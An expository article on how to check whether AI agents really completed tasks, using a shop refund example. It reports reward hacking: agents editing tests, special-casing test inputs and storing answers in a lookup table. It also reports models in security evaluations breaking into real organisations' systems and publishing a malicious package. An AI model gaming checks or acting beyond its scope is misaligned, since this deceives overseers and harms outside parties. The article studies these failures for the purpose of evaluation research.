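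Correcting one kind of error can introduce the other. The shop could catch run B by requiring the card number on the refund to match the one on the purchase. But if the bank has replaced a customer's expired card, that assertion may fail a correct refund.

### When the agent works towards the check

An agent can accidentally produce a wrong solution that passes its tests. But coding agents often see the tests and can retry after failing, and developers also train models by rewarding passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how rewarding wrong solutions that pass makes a model more likely to produce similar ones. When a model appears to deliberately exploit the check instead of doing the task, this is called *reward hacking*.

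The more wrong solutions pass a check, the weaker a pass is as evidence that a solution is correct. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and all of its correct solutions pass, along with 10% of the 40 wrong ones. Then 64 solutions pass, and 94% of those are correct. Now suppose the agent gets better at satisfying the check but no better at the tasks, so that half of its wrong solutions pass. Its score rises to 80, but only 75% of the solutions that pass are correct. If every wrong solution passed, the score would be 100, and a pass would be no evidence that a solution was correct.

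Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how readily agents do this by giving them tests they could not pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, say from 2 to 3. In others they kept the original test and added a second that required a different answer for the same input. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass was a violation.

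GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where the test's expected answer had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. An agent might pass the first kind honestly, by deciding that the test reflects what the user wants and the instructions are out of date. This can't explain passing contradictory tests, because no ordinary function can return two different answers for the same input. Agents passed by editing the tests, recognizing the test inputs and treating them specially, or redefining equality so that every comparison was true. Some counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

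The rates depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed answer. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the instructions from loose to strict reduced its rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for the agents tested but also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. These figures don't measure how many passes on ordinary tasks are achieved without doing the work, because an agent can also pass those tasks by doing it.

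*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of tests on solvable tasks. Agents had to build 30 large programs, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. They could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways that the written specification already required. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and differences between models appeared only on the hidden ones.

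In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on a compiler for the programming language C inside a search program that kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. One early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. The search program selected this later version because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

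Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which is too broad because they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. This is why one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Making the visible tests more thorough helped in some cases. Adding tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

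The Qwen Team measured the effect in training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, its model solved 40.2% of tasks cleanly and passed another 28.6% by exploits such as looking up the published fix. The team then removed unclear tasks from the training data and penalized exploits that it detected in the record of the agent's actions. The share of tasks the model solved cleanly rose to 60.5%, and the share it passed by exploits fell to 0.6%. If the two shares add up to the overall pass rate, that rate fell from 69% to 61%, so someone comparing only pass rates would have preferred the earlier model, even though it solved fewer tasks cleanly.

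### Looking for gaps on purpose

*Mutation testing* uses faulty results to test the check. The shop can do this without running an agent. It takes the database that run A leaves behind, changes one thing at a time, and applies the check to each altered copy.

| Change to run A's final database | Verdict of the refund check | Is the result still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund entry shows $41 instead of $40 | Fail | No |
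| Order 17 has the status "pending" | Fail | No |
| Refund goes to another card | Pass | No |
| A second $40 refund entry exists | Pass | No |
| Refund has a different internal reference number | Pass | Yes |
| Another customer's address is missing | Pass | No |

The wrong card is the same failure as in run B. The double refund exposes a new gap, because the check passes if there is at least one $40 refund entry, even though there should be exactly one. Two more assertions would close both gaps. The missing address is harder to check for, because it is one of an open-ended set of changes that nobody asked for.

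The check should still accept the changed reference number, but only someone who knows the shop can tell that this change is harmless and the others are not. Mutation testing therefore finds possible gaps in the check but does not solve the oracle problem. It also finds only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to generate. Changing the database cannot reveal that the bank never carried out the transfer, or that an agent reached the right result by a faulty method.

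Silva and colleagues were able to measure what such a search can miss, which is rare, because they eventually established whether each specification in their collection was strong or weak. Their automatic search mutated each program, kept the mutants that still satisfied the specification, and ran them on generated inputs to look for outputs that differed from the original program's. It exposed 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications and missed the other 268, so the lack of a surviving fault did not prove that a specification was strong.

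Differential testing needs a second result to compare with, but not a list of possible faults. The shop could have an experienced employee handle the same request on a copy of the database, and run B's database would then differ from the employee's in the card field. If the employee and the agent both misread the policy the same way, the databases would match and the test would miss the error. When the databases differ, someone still has to decide which one is right, or whether both are, and Wang and colleagues couldn't do that for two-thirds of the patches they inspected. The comparison also covers only the requests that somebody tries. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that their hidden tests are finite and so can't certify that a program meets its whole specification.

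For some formal specifications, a proof can replace the search. To show that a specification is strong, Silva and colleagues write a small program that calls a method twice with the same input. The verifier must prove that the two outputs are equal using only the method's specification, not its code. If it succeeds, the specification permits only one output for each input. But that output may be wrong. The newsletter Computer Things has an example of a function called "inc", short for "increment", that subtracts one from its input. A postcondition requiring the result to equal x − 1 would be strong by this definition, and the function would always satisfy it. A reader has to know that "inc" was supposed to add to see the mistake.

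## Side effects and changes nobody asked about

In run C the agent makes the refund but also deletes another customer's address. The refund check would pass no matter how many addresses the agent deleted. An assertion about addresses would catch run C, but not a run in which the agent changes a price, closes an account or cancels order 18. The shop needs a way to rule out all such changes without listing them.

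### The frame problem

A postcondition specifies what must be true at the end and doesn't restrict anything else. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this problem in 1969, while working out how a program could reason about actions, and called it the *frame problem*. If painting a block makes it red, it doesn't follow logically that the block stays where it was or that the other blocks keep their colours. Somebody has to state those facts separately. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there could be nearly 100,000 statements to add, almost all of them about facts that an action leaves unchanged.

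A *frame condition* specifies what an action must leave unchanged. Meyer's postcondition for adding a child to a tree node has no frame condition. It requires the node to have one more child than before, so a routine that added the child and renamed all its siblings would meet it.

Contract languages avoid the 100,000 statements by listing what may change and forbidding all other changes. In Dafny, the language of the ladder example, this list is called a *modifies clause*. The verifier rejects a method if any line could write to an object that isn't in the list, unless the method created that object itself. The clause only limits where the method may write, so the postcondition still has to specify what it writes there.

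Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, turns the same idea into a rule of proof. In this extension of Hoare's logic, P * R means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The *frame rule* is:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P * R} C {Q * R}

The side condition is that C must not change any variable that R mentions.

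The rule works because a triple in separation logic guarantees something Hoare's did not: if program C starts in the memory P describes, it accesses no other existing memory. Suppose C writes 5 into memory cell a, and R is "cell b holds 7". The rule lets us conclude that afterwards a holds 5 and b still holds 7. If the rule used an ordinary "and" instead of the star, this conclusion could be false, because a and b might name the same cell.

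The side condition is needed because the star separates memory cells but not program variables. If R is "cell b holds the value of y" and C adds one to y, R becomes false even though C never touched b.

Nobody can prove such a triple about a language model, but a shop can get a similar guarantee by restricting the agent's tools. If the only tool that can change data issues refunds on a named order, no run can delete an address, whatever the model does. This guarantee depends on the tools behaving as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, wrote contracts for benchmark tools and compared the tools' behavior with them. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data differed from their descriptions. In τ²-Bench, a tool for adding mobile data is described as requiring an active phone line, but it added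 40 gigabytes and an $80 bill to a suspended line.

The contracts included frame clauses, which limit what a tool may change. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to supply both frame clauses for the mobile data tool themselves, because no text describing the tool covered what it should leave unchanged.

### A frame condition for the refund

With "old" for values at the start of the run, as in Meyer's contracts, a frame condition for the refund has three parts:

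- The refund table contains all its old rows, unchanged, and exactly one new row.
- In the row for order 17, only the status and the time of the last update may differ from their old values.
- Every other table, and every other row of the order table, is the same as before.

Run C violates the last part, and the double refund from the mutation test violates the first. Run B satisfies all three parts because the wrong card number is in a row the agent was allowed to add. The shop therefore still needs an assertion about the card.

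The last part also covers prices, accounts and any table the shop adds later, without anyone having to list them. But it is easy to make this part too strict. If the shop's software reduces a customer's loyalty points after a refund, the condition as written fails every correct run. The easiest way to find such problems is to carry out the task correctly once and look at everything that changed.

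### Comparing the state before and after

To evaluate this frame condition, a check needs the old values. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, get them by keeping a copy of the starting state. Their agents work in replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The comparison takes six steps:

1. Load a fresh environment with known contents and save every table.
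2. Let the agent work until it finishes or reaches a limit.
3. Save every table again.
4. Match the rows by their identifiers and list those that the run added, deleted or changed.
5. Cross off each change that the task's assertions call for, and any change to fields on an ignore list, such as timestamps.
6. Fail the run if anything is left.

For run C, the list would look like this:

| Change between the two copies | What permits it | Left over? |
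|---|---|---|
| New refund row: order 17, $40, purchase card | Assertion: exactly one new refund | No |
| Order 17 has the status "refunded" | Assertion about the order's status | No |
| Order 17 has a new update time | Ignore list | No |
| Another customer's address is missing | Nothing | Yes |

In Agent-Diff, a run with a leftover change scores zero, even if it did everything the task asked for.

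Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check for changes to unrelated data. That seems wrong, because τ-bench compares the final database with an expected one that includes everything that should have stayed the same. If an agent deleted an unrelated address, for example, the two databases would differ.

ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft and the data company Toloka released in 2026, works the same way. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The request must appear on the booking, and the support ticket must be marked solved. The test computes a hash (a short code derived from the data) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the expected database. A language model judges only whether the agent told the guest that the room was subject to availability.

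Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 65% of its runs. It passed 91% of the tasks at least once but only 25% all 20 times. Microsoft sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average, 77.5% failed because the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and 12.1% because it made a wrong change. Wrong changes include wrong values and wrong records as well as side effects, so side effects were the main cause of less than 12.1% of failures. Some of the other failed runs may also have had side effects, since each run has only one main cause.

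*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much hand-written checks can miss by comparing the full database before and after each run in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company help desk that has its own checks. In one task, the agent should stop because an advisory board hasn't approved a change to the company's systems. The three models in the main test damaged the database in 20 runs of this task, and the benchmark's checks passed 18 of them. Those checks tested whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change had moved to a new status, but in the 18 runs the agents had edited descriptions, notes or plans. These unrequested edits are less harmful than making an unapproved change, but they are still damage that the checks missed.

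The damage also varied from run to run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of its 32 runs of this task. At that rate, a single test run would show no damage 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke occasional damage, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

A comparison covers only what somebody decided to save. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares user roles, permissions, settings and data-retention rules as well as the data. Comparing the data alone could miss a shortened retention period, which may delete nothing during the run but cause the database to delete records a week later. Before the experiment, the researchers injected known damage into every type of database they used to confirm that the comparison detected it. After each run, they tried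 to recover the lost data to separate permanent losses from repairable ones.

### What the comparison misses

Suppose the agent deletes the customer's address, notices the mistake and types it back in. The copies of the database from before and after the run are identical, so comparing them finds nothing. If the warehouse printed a shipping label in between, a parcel has gone out without an address. An agent could also give itself administrator rights, read every customer's file and then remove the rights. A log of every write would show the deletion and the changes to the agent's rights. Even a simple counter that goes up by one whenever a row is added, changed or removed would help, because deleting and restoring a row would raise it by two.

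Other effects never enter the saved tables. If the refund agent emails order 17's details to the wrong person, the shop's tables may look exactly as they do after run A. *Transactions* let a database cancel a group of changes together, but they can't unsend an email. *Safe by Accident* (2026), which tests code written by language models, includes eight tasks that combine a database with an outside effect such as an email or a file. Test environments can record some outside effects by simulating them, so that a sent message becomes a row in a table. Agent-Diff does this for Slack messages, but its replicas leave out internal effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to the evaluation.

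The subtraction in step 5 can also remove a harmful change, because an ignored or permitted field may still hold a bad value. If the shop lets agents write freely in an order's notes field, an agent could paste the customer's full card number there, and the comparison would discard that change. A narrower permission, such as "the note may contain only the refund reference", solves this, but it takes more work to write, and agents that add a harmless sentence would fail the check.

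### AppWorld and the second payment request

AppWorld is a test environment with simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, which take an average of 9.8 calls to the apps, and it checks the final database with hand-written assertions. Some assertions test for collateral damage. In one task, the agent must send Venmo requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether each new request matches the share its receiver owes. They also check that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request.

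Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, ran the benchmark's own solution to this task with its last call repeated. One coworker received two requests for the same money, but the run still passed. The tests look up requests by receiver, so the duplicate merges with the original, and no test counts the requests.

Abrich repeated the last call in 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The repeat added no write in 11 templates, and the tests rejected it in three others. The duplicate passed in all six variants of the remaining two templates, the dinner task and one that adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion per template to require the right number of new rows rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. The tests also rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out work or entered a wrong value, so AppWorld's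 postconditions were stronger than its frame conditions, at least against these edits. Abrich chose the edits after reading the tests, so the counts aren't error rates.

Agents repeat calls like this without prompting. In the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, agents created a payment request in 249 and sent the same call twice in 29 of those. All 29 runs failed, and in nine of them the failed tests included a count of new requests. But the dinner task is also in the training set, and three published training methods would give a duplicate the full reward, so training would not discourage it.

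The same study tested WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. A script in the web page sets a warning flag when an agent fills in a field that the task doesn't mention. Submitting the form usually loads a new page, which erases the flag. When the verifier ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. In a follow-up experiment, a version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

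### Asking people, or language models, to look

Some environments have no database that someone can copy. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents from five benchmarks. They looked at the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and answered separate questions about whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it had repeated the same actions in a loop. An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the right one gets a mark for side effects whether or not it succeeded. The side-effects question covers risky actions as well as actual damage, so it is broader than a comparison of states.

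Language models were poor substitutes for the experts in judging side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reported side effects, the experts agreed about 7% of the time. Newer judges still miss many side effects. On AgentHorizon, a 2026 benchmark cited by Abrich, the best judge for this category, GPT-5.5, correctly identified the problem in 24.1% of the 232 runs labeled as having bad side effects.

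### Impact measures in reinforcement learning

Before language-model agents, reinforcement learning researchers tried to discourage side effects without writing frame conditions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward based on how much the agent had changed the world. In a standard example, a robot crossing a room should walk around a vase even if nobody has mentioned vases.

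Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into a *baseline*, the state to compare with, and a measure of distance from it. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, S is the set of all states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. At each step, the agent receives the task's reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

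A world with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. From the baseline with both intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so the penalty is 2/4. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the other.

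The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one test world, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry customer, because eating the sushi is irreversible. The baseline can instead be the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a second test world, an agent with this baseline earned its reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back to break, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Catching delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks three steps later, also requires predicting what follows from each state.

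Comparing the state before and after a run has a similar weakness, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. If the shop's software archives an old order during the run, the comparison wrongly counts that change as the agent's. Agent-Diff and ThinkingBox avoid this by giving every run its own isolated environment. For a live shop, an evaluator could instead compare the final state with that of a copy on which no agent acted. This method can also test whether the agent caused the result.

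*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The method produced cautious and effective behavior even when those goals were random.

Both measures are hard to compute outside small worlds, which is the main objection to them. Relative reachability averages over every possible state, and a shop's database has far too many. It also weights every state equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. The penalty's weight, β, has to be low enough to let an agent break eggs for an omelette and high enough to stop it from breaking the vase. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes similar criticisms of attainable utility preservation, which requires a separate calculation for every extra goal, has no principled way to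 set the penalty's weight, and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often violations occur. The paper's own method replaces those calculations with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight as the agent runs, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found that its own tests had caused side effects on other organizations' computers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration error.

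Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes what followed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another organization's systems but stopped when it recognized that they were real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

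Comparing the test machines before and after could not have revealed this damage, because it was on computers outside the test. Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. The instructions also lacked a frame condition, since none specified which systems the model should leave alone.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test setup. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so they arguably had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's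 beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model the results from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of them. The investigators also restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, with added signs that the internet was real. It then mentioned that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead with publishing about as often as before. Only telling it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live outside system stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

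The other two models Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. The research model stopped, but this may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When the investigators gave it an explicit way to abandon the exercise, it did so every time, shortly after losing contact with its assigned target.

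Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, and no sign that the models had goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because a model can correctly identify the simulation as not real.

The investigators also tried adding the missing frame condition, as a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic believes that cutting the test machines off from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

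## Whether the agent caused the result

In run D the agent does nothing, a scheduled job in the shop's software refunds order 17, and the check passes. Comparing the database before and after the run doesn't expose the problem, because the only changes are the ones the task called for. If the database doesn't record who created each entry, the evaluator needs another way to find out whether the agent issued the refund.

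### The but-for test and preemption

Courts face a similar question when they decide who caused an injury. Under the *but-for test*, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. In run D, the order would have been refunded without the agent, so the agent didn't cause the refund. In run A, if the shop has no scheduled job, the order would not have been refunded without the agent's call, so the call was a cause.

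Now suppose run A takes place in a shop that does have the job. The agent refunds order 17 at two o'clock. At three, the job looks for eligible orders still awaiting a refund and skips order 17. Without the agent, the job would have refunded it an hour later, so by the but-for test the agent's call didn't cause the refund. But the call, not the job, created the refund entry.

This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause acts first and stops a backup from producing the same result. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, yet most people would still call Suzy's throw the cause.

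### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused one particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". They describe a situation by a set of variables and by equations for how each variable depends on the others. In Halpern's simplified version from 2015, an event is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

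1. The event and the result both happened.
2. If we change the event while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, the result no longer happens.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

The second condition is the but-for test with permission to hold some facts fixed. The refund with a backup needs five variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

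- A: the agent calls the refund tool.
- J: the scheduled job is switched on.
- P: the agent's refund goes through.
- Q: the job's refund goes through.
- R: order 17 ends up refunded.

The equations are P = A, Q = 1 only if J = 1 and P = 0, and R = 1 if either P or Q is 1. In the actual run, A, J, P and R are all 1 and Q is 0.

If we change only A to 0, then P becomes 0, the job steps in, Q becomes 1, and the order still gets its refund, so the but-for test fails. But the definition allows us to hold Q at 0, because the job didn't in fact issue a refund. Changing A to 0 then makes P and R 0 as well, so the agent's call is an actual cause. The job is not a cause, because switching it off leaves R at 1 whichever other variables we hold fixed. In run D, the agent made no call that could be a cause.

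The original definition also let evaluators imagine other variables at values they never had. In a case Halpern discusses, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third shoots a prisoner dead. Oddly, loading the unused gun counted as a cause of the death, because evaluators could imagine that the second man had fired and the third had not. The equivalent in the shop is an agent that drafts a refund for a supervisor to approve. If the supervisor never approves it and the scheduled job pays the customer, the draft contributed nothing, and Halpern's 2015 version gives that result.

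A standing objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave out P and Q, the equation for R becomes "R = 1 if either A or J is 1". This smaller model predicts the same final result for every combination of A and J, but the agent's call is no longer a cause, because there is no Q to hold at 0. Only A and J together meet the definition, so each is what Halpern calls *part of a cause*. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect, where adding a variable removes a cause even though the two models are logically equivalent. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) calls this dependence the most severe issue with the Halpern–Pearl account.

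Halpern regards it as a feature. He argues that including variables for how a result came about suggests the model's author cares about the mechanism. So an evaluator who wants to know which program made the refund should include P and Q, and one who only cares whether the customer got paid can leave them out. This seems right for refunds, but it means two evaluators can disagree about the same run without either making a mistake. Including Q also requires evidence about it, such as a log of who created each entry, which the refund check doesn't read.

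According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the Halpern–Pearl definitions are still the most influential, but researchers keep finding counterexamples and proposing alternatives. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) repairs the but-for test for sequences of actions by replacing the cause and every action it preempted with actions that do nothing. In the shop, this means replaying run A on a copy of the system with both the agent's call and the scheduled job disabled. The order then stays unrefunded, but someone has to know about the job to disable it.

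### The do-nothing baseline

Evaluators can apply the but-for test to a whole agent by replacing it with one that takes no action. They load the same starting state, let any scheduled jobs and simulated people carry on as usual, and apply the check at the end. If this *do-nothing baseline* passes, a pass on that task is no evidence that an agent did anything.

The baseline has the same problem with preemption as the but-for test. In a shop with the scheduled job, the baseline passes even though the agent issued the refund in run A, so it is a poor way to find out who issued the refund. But a manager deciding whether to pay for the agent may care more about what the agent adds, which here is only a refund issued an hour sooner.

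In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database stays unchanged. The do-nothing agent, which returned only empty responses, therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu's slides for a talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the same 35% for o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model. The retail tasks are less vulnerable because only 6% of them call for a refusal.

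The GPT-4o agent's lower score doesn't mean it was less useful than an empty response. Out of every 100 airline tasks, the do-nothing agent passes the 38 that call for a refusal and fails the other 62. An agent that passed 13 of the refusals and 22 of the others would score only 35, but it would have helped 22 customers whom the do-nothing agent couldn't. The overall score doesn't show this, so it would be better to report the two groups separately. When an agent scores above 38%, the baseline does show how many of the other 62 tasks it must have passed. An agent that scores 80%, for example, must have passed at least 42 of them.

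In a proper refusal, the agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable, and tells the customer. An empty response leaves the database in the same state, so an evaluator can only tell the two apart by reading the messages or tool calls.

This is one of the cases behind Zhu and colleagues' *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, guidelines for people who build or use tests of agents. The checklist has two central requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure, and *outcome validity* means that a pass shows that the task succeeded. The do-nothing agent's pass violates task validity because it required no knowledge of airline tickets. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

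Some other flaws also concern how a result came about. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, so a program could read an answer instead of calculating it. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications, and one kind of attack should trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The check tested only whether anything had contacted the server, which the agent could do directly. When the researchers blocked this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%. A do-nothing baseline would miss both flaws, because the agent has to act to exploit them.

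### Passes caused by the simulated customer

The test environment can also produce a pass by accident. In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. In *Beyond Task Completion*, an audit of how agents reached their successful results, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found conversations in which the customer approved an action and wrote the marker in the same message. The agent then had no turn left to act, so the database stayed unchanged, which happened to be the expected result.

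This happened to two models on the same task. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, but the airline's policy forbids cancelling or changing it. GPT-5 tried to transfer the customer to a human against the customer's wishes, but it correctly refused the cancellation and the change. It then offered a new flight for $186, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before GPT-5 could book the flight. If it had, the benchmark would have failed it, because the expected database contains no new booking.

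Mistral Large 3 offered to cancel the ticket anyway and to add a $100 travel certificate that the customer wasn't entitled to. The customer accepted, and again the conversation ended too soon. Both runs received full marks. Had the conversations continued, GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 would both have failed, but only Mistral Large 3 would have deserved it.

Cao and colleagues infer from the transcripts what each model would have done next. An evaluator could test this inference by going back to the customer's last message, removing the stop marker, and running the agent from there several times. Accidental passes of this kind seem to be uncommon. The researchers inspected by hand 63 successful Mistral runs in which a language model had flagged violations, and four of them involved the stop marker. A do-nothing baseline would at least have shown that a pass on this task means little, because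 the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

People who verify hardware designs have a similar problem with proofs. Take the rule "every request is eventually granted", which in logical form is:

always (request → eventually grant)

An if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The rule "if a request is made, it is granted" therefore holds *vacuously* if nobody ever makes a request, even for a system that can't grant one. Model checking doesn't help either if none of the model's executions contains a request.

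*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when they first verified a new hardware design. The IBM researchers reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

To detect vacuity, an engineer makes the rule stricter and checks it again. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the aim as finding properties that hold and could be strengthened without failing. For the request rule, the method is as follows:

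1. Check the original rule. Suppose it holds.
2. Replace "eventually grant" with "false", which gives: always (request → false). This can hold only if there is never a request.
3. Check the new rule. If it also holds, the original pass was vacuous.
4. If the new rule fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. The original rule holds in every run, so this one also shows a request that the system grants.

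*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls a run like the one in step 4 an *interesting witness*. Such a run gives the engineer a concrete example of the rule at work.

This simple replacement works when the replaced part occurs only once in the rule. When it occurs several times, adding irrelevant variables to the model can change the verdict from vacuous to non-vacuous, much as extra variables can change a verdict about causation. Gurfinkel and Chechik developed a definition of vacuity that such additions don't affect.

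Run D satisfies the rule "every refund the agent issued was for an eligible order" vacuously, because the agent issued no refunds. It would also satisfy "every refund the agent issued was for an order on the moon". A whole set of tests can have the same problem. Suppose an agent passes 300 test runs, and the shop wants to know how often it will wrongly refund an ineligible order. If all 300 orders were eligible, the runs contain no evidence about this. If 30 were ineligible, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for such orders, rather than the 1% it would give if all 300 were ineligible. So the shop should count how often the "if" part of each rule was met in its tests.

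In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for vacuous checks among those that decide whether an agent has finished a step of its work. A check that a document contains no errors, for example, may pass if the agent deletes the document. They found 47 vacuous checks in 57 of their own agent workflows, all in code that had already passed review and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to the series of court reports it was written to recognize, so it missed invented cases cited to any other series.

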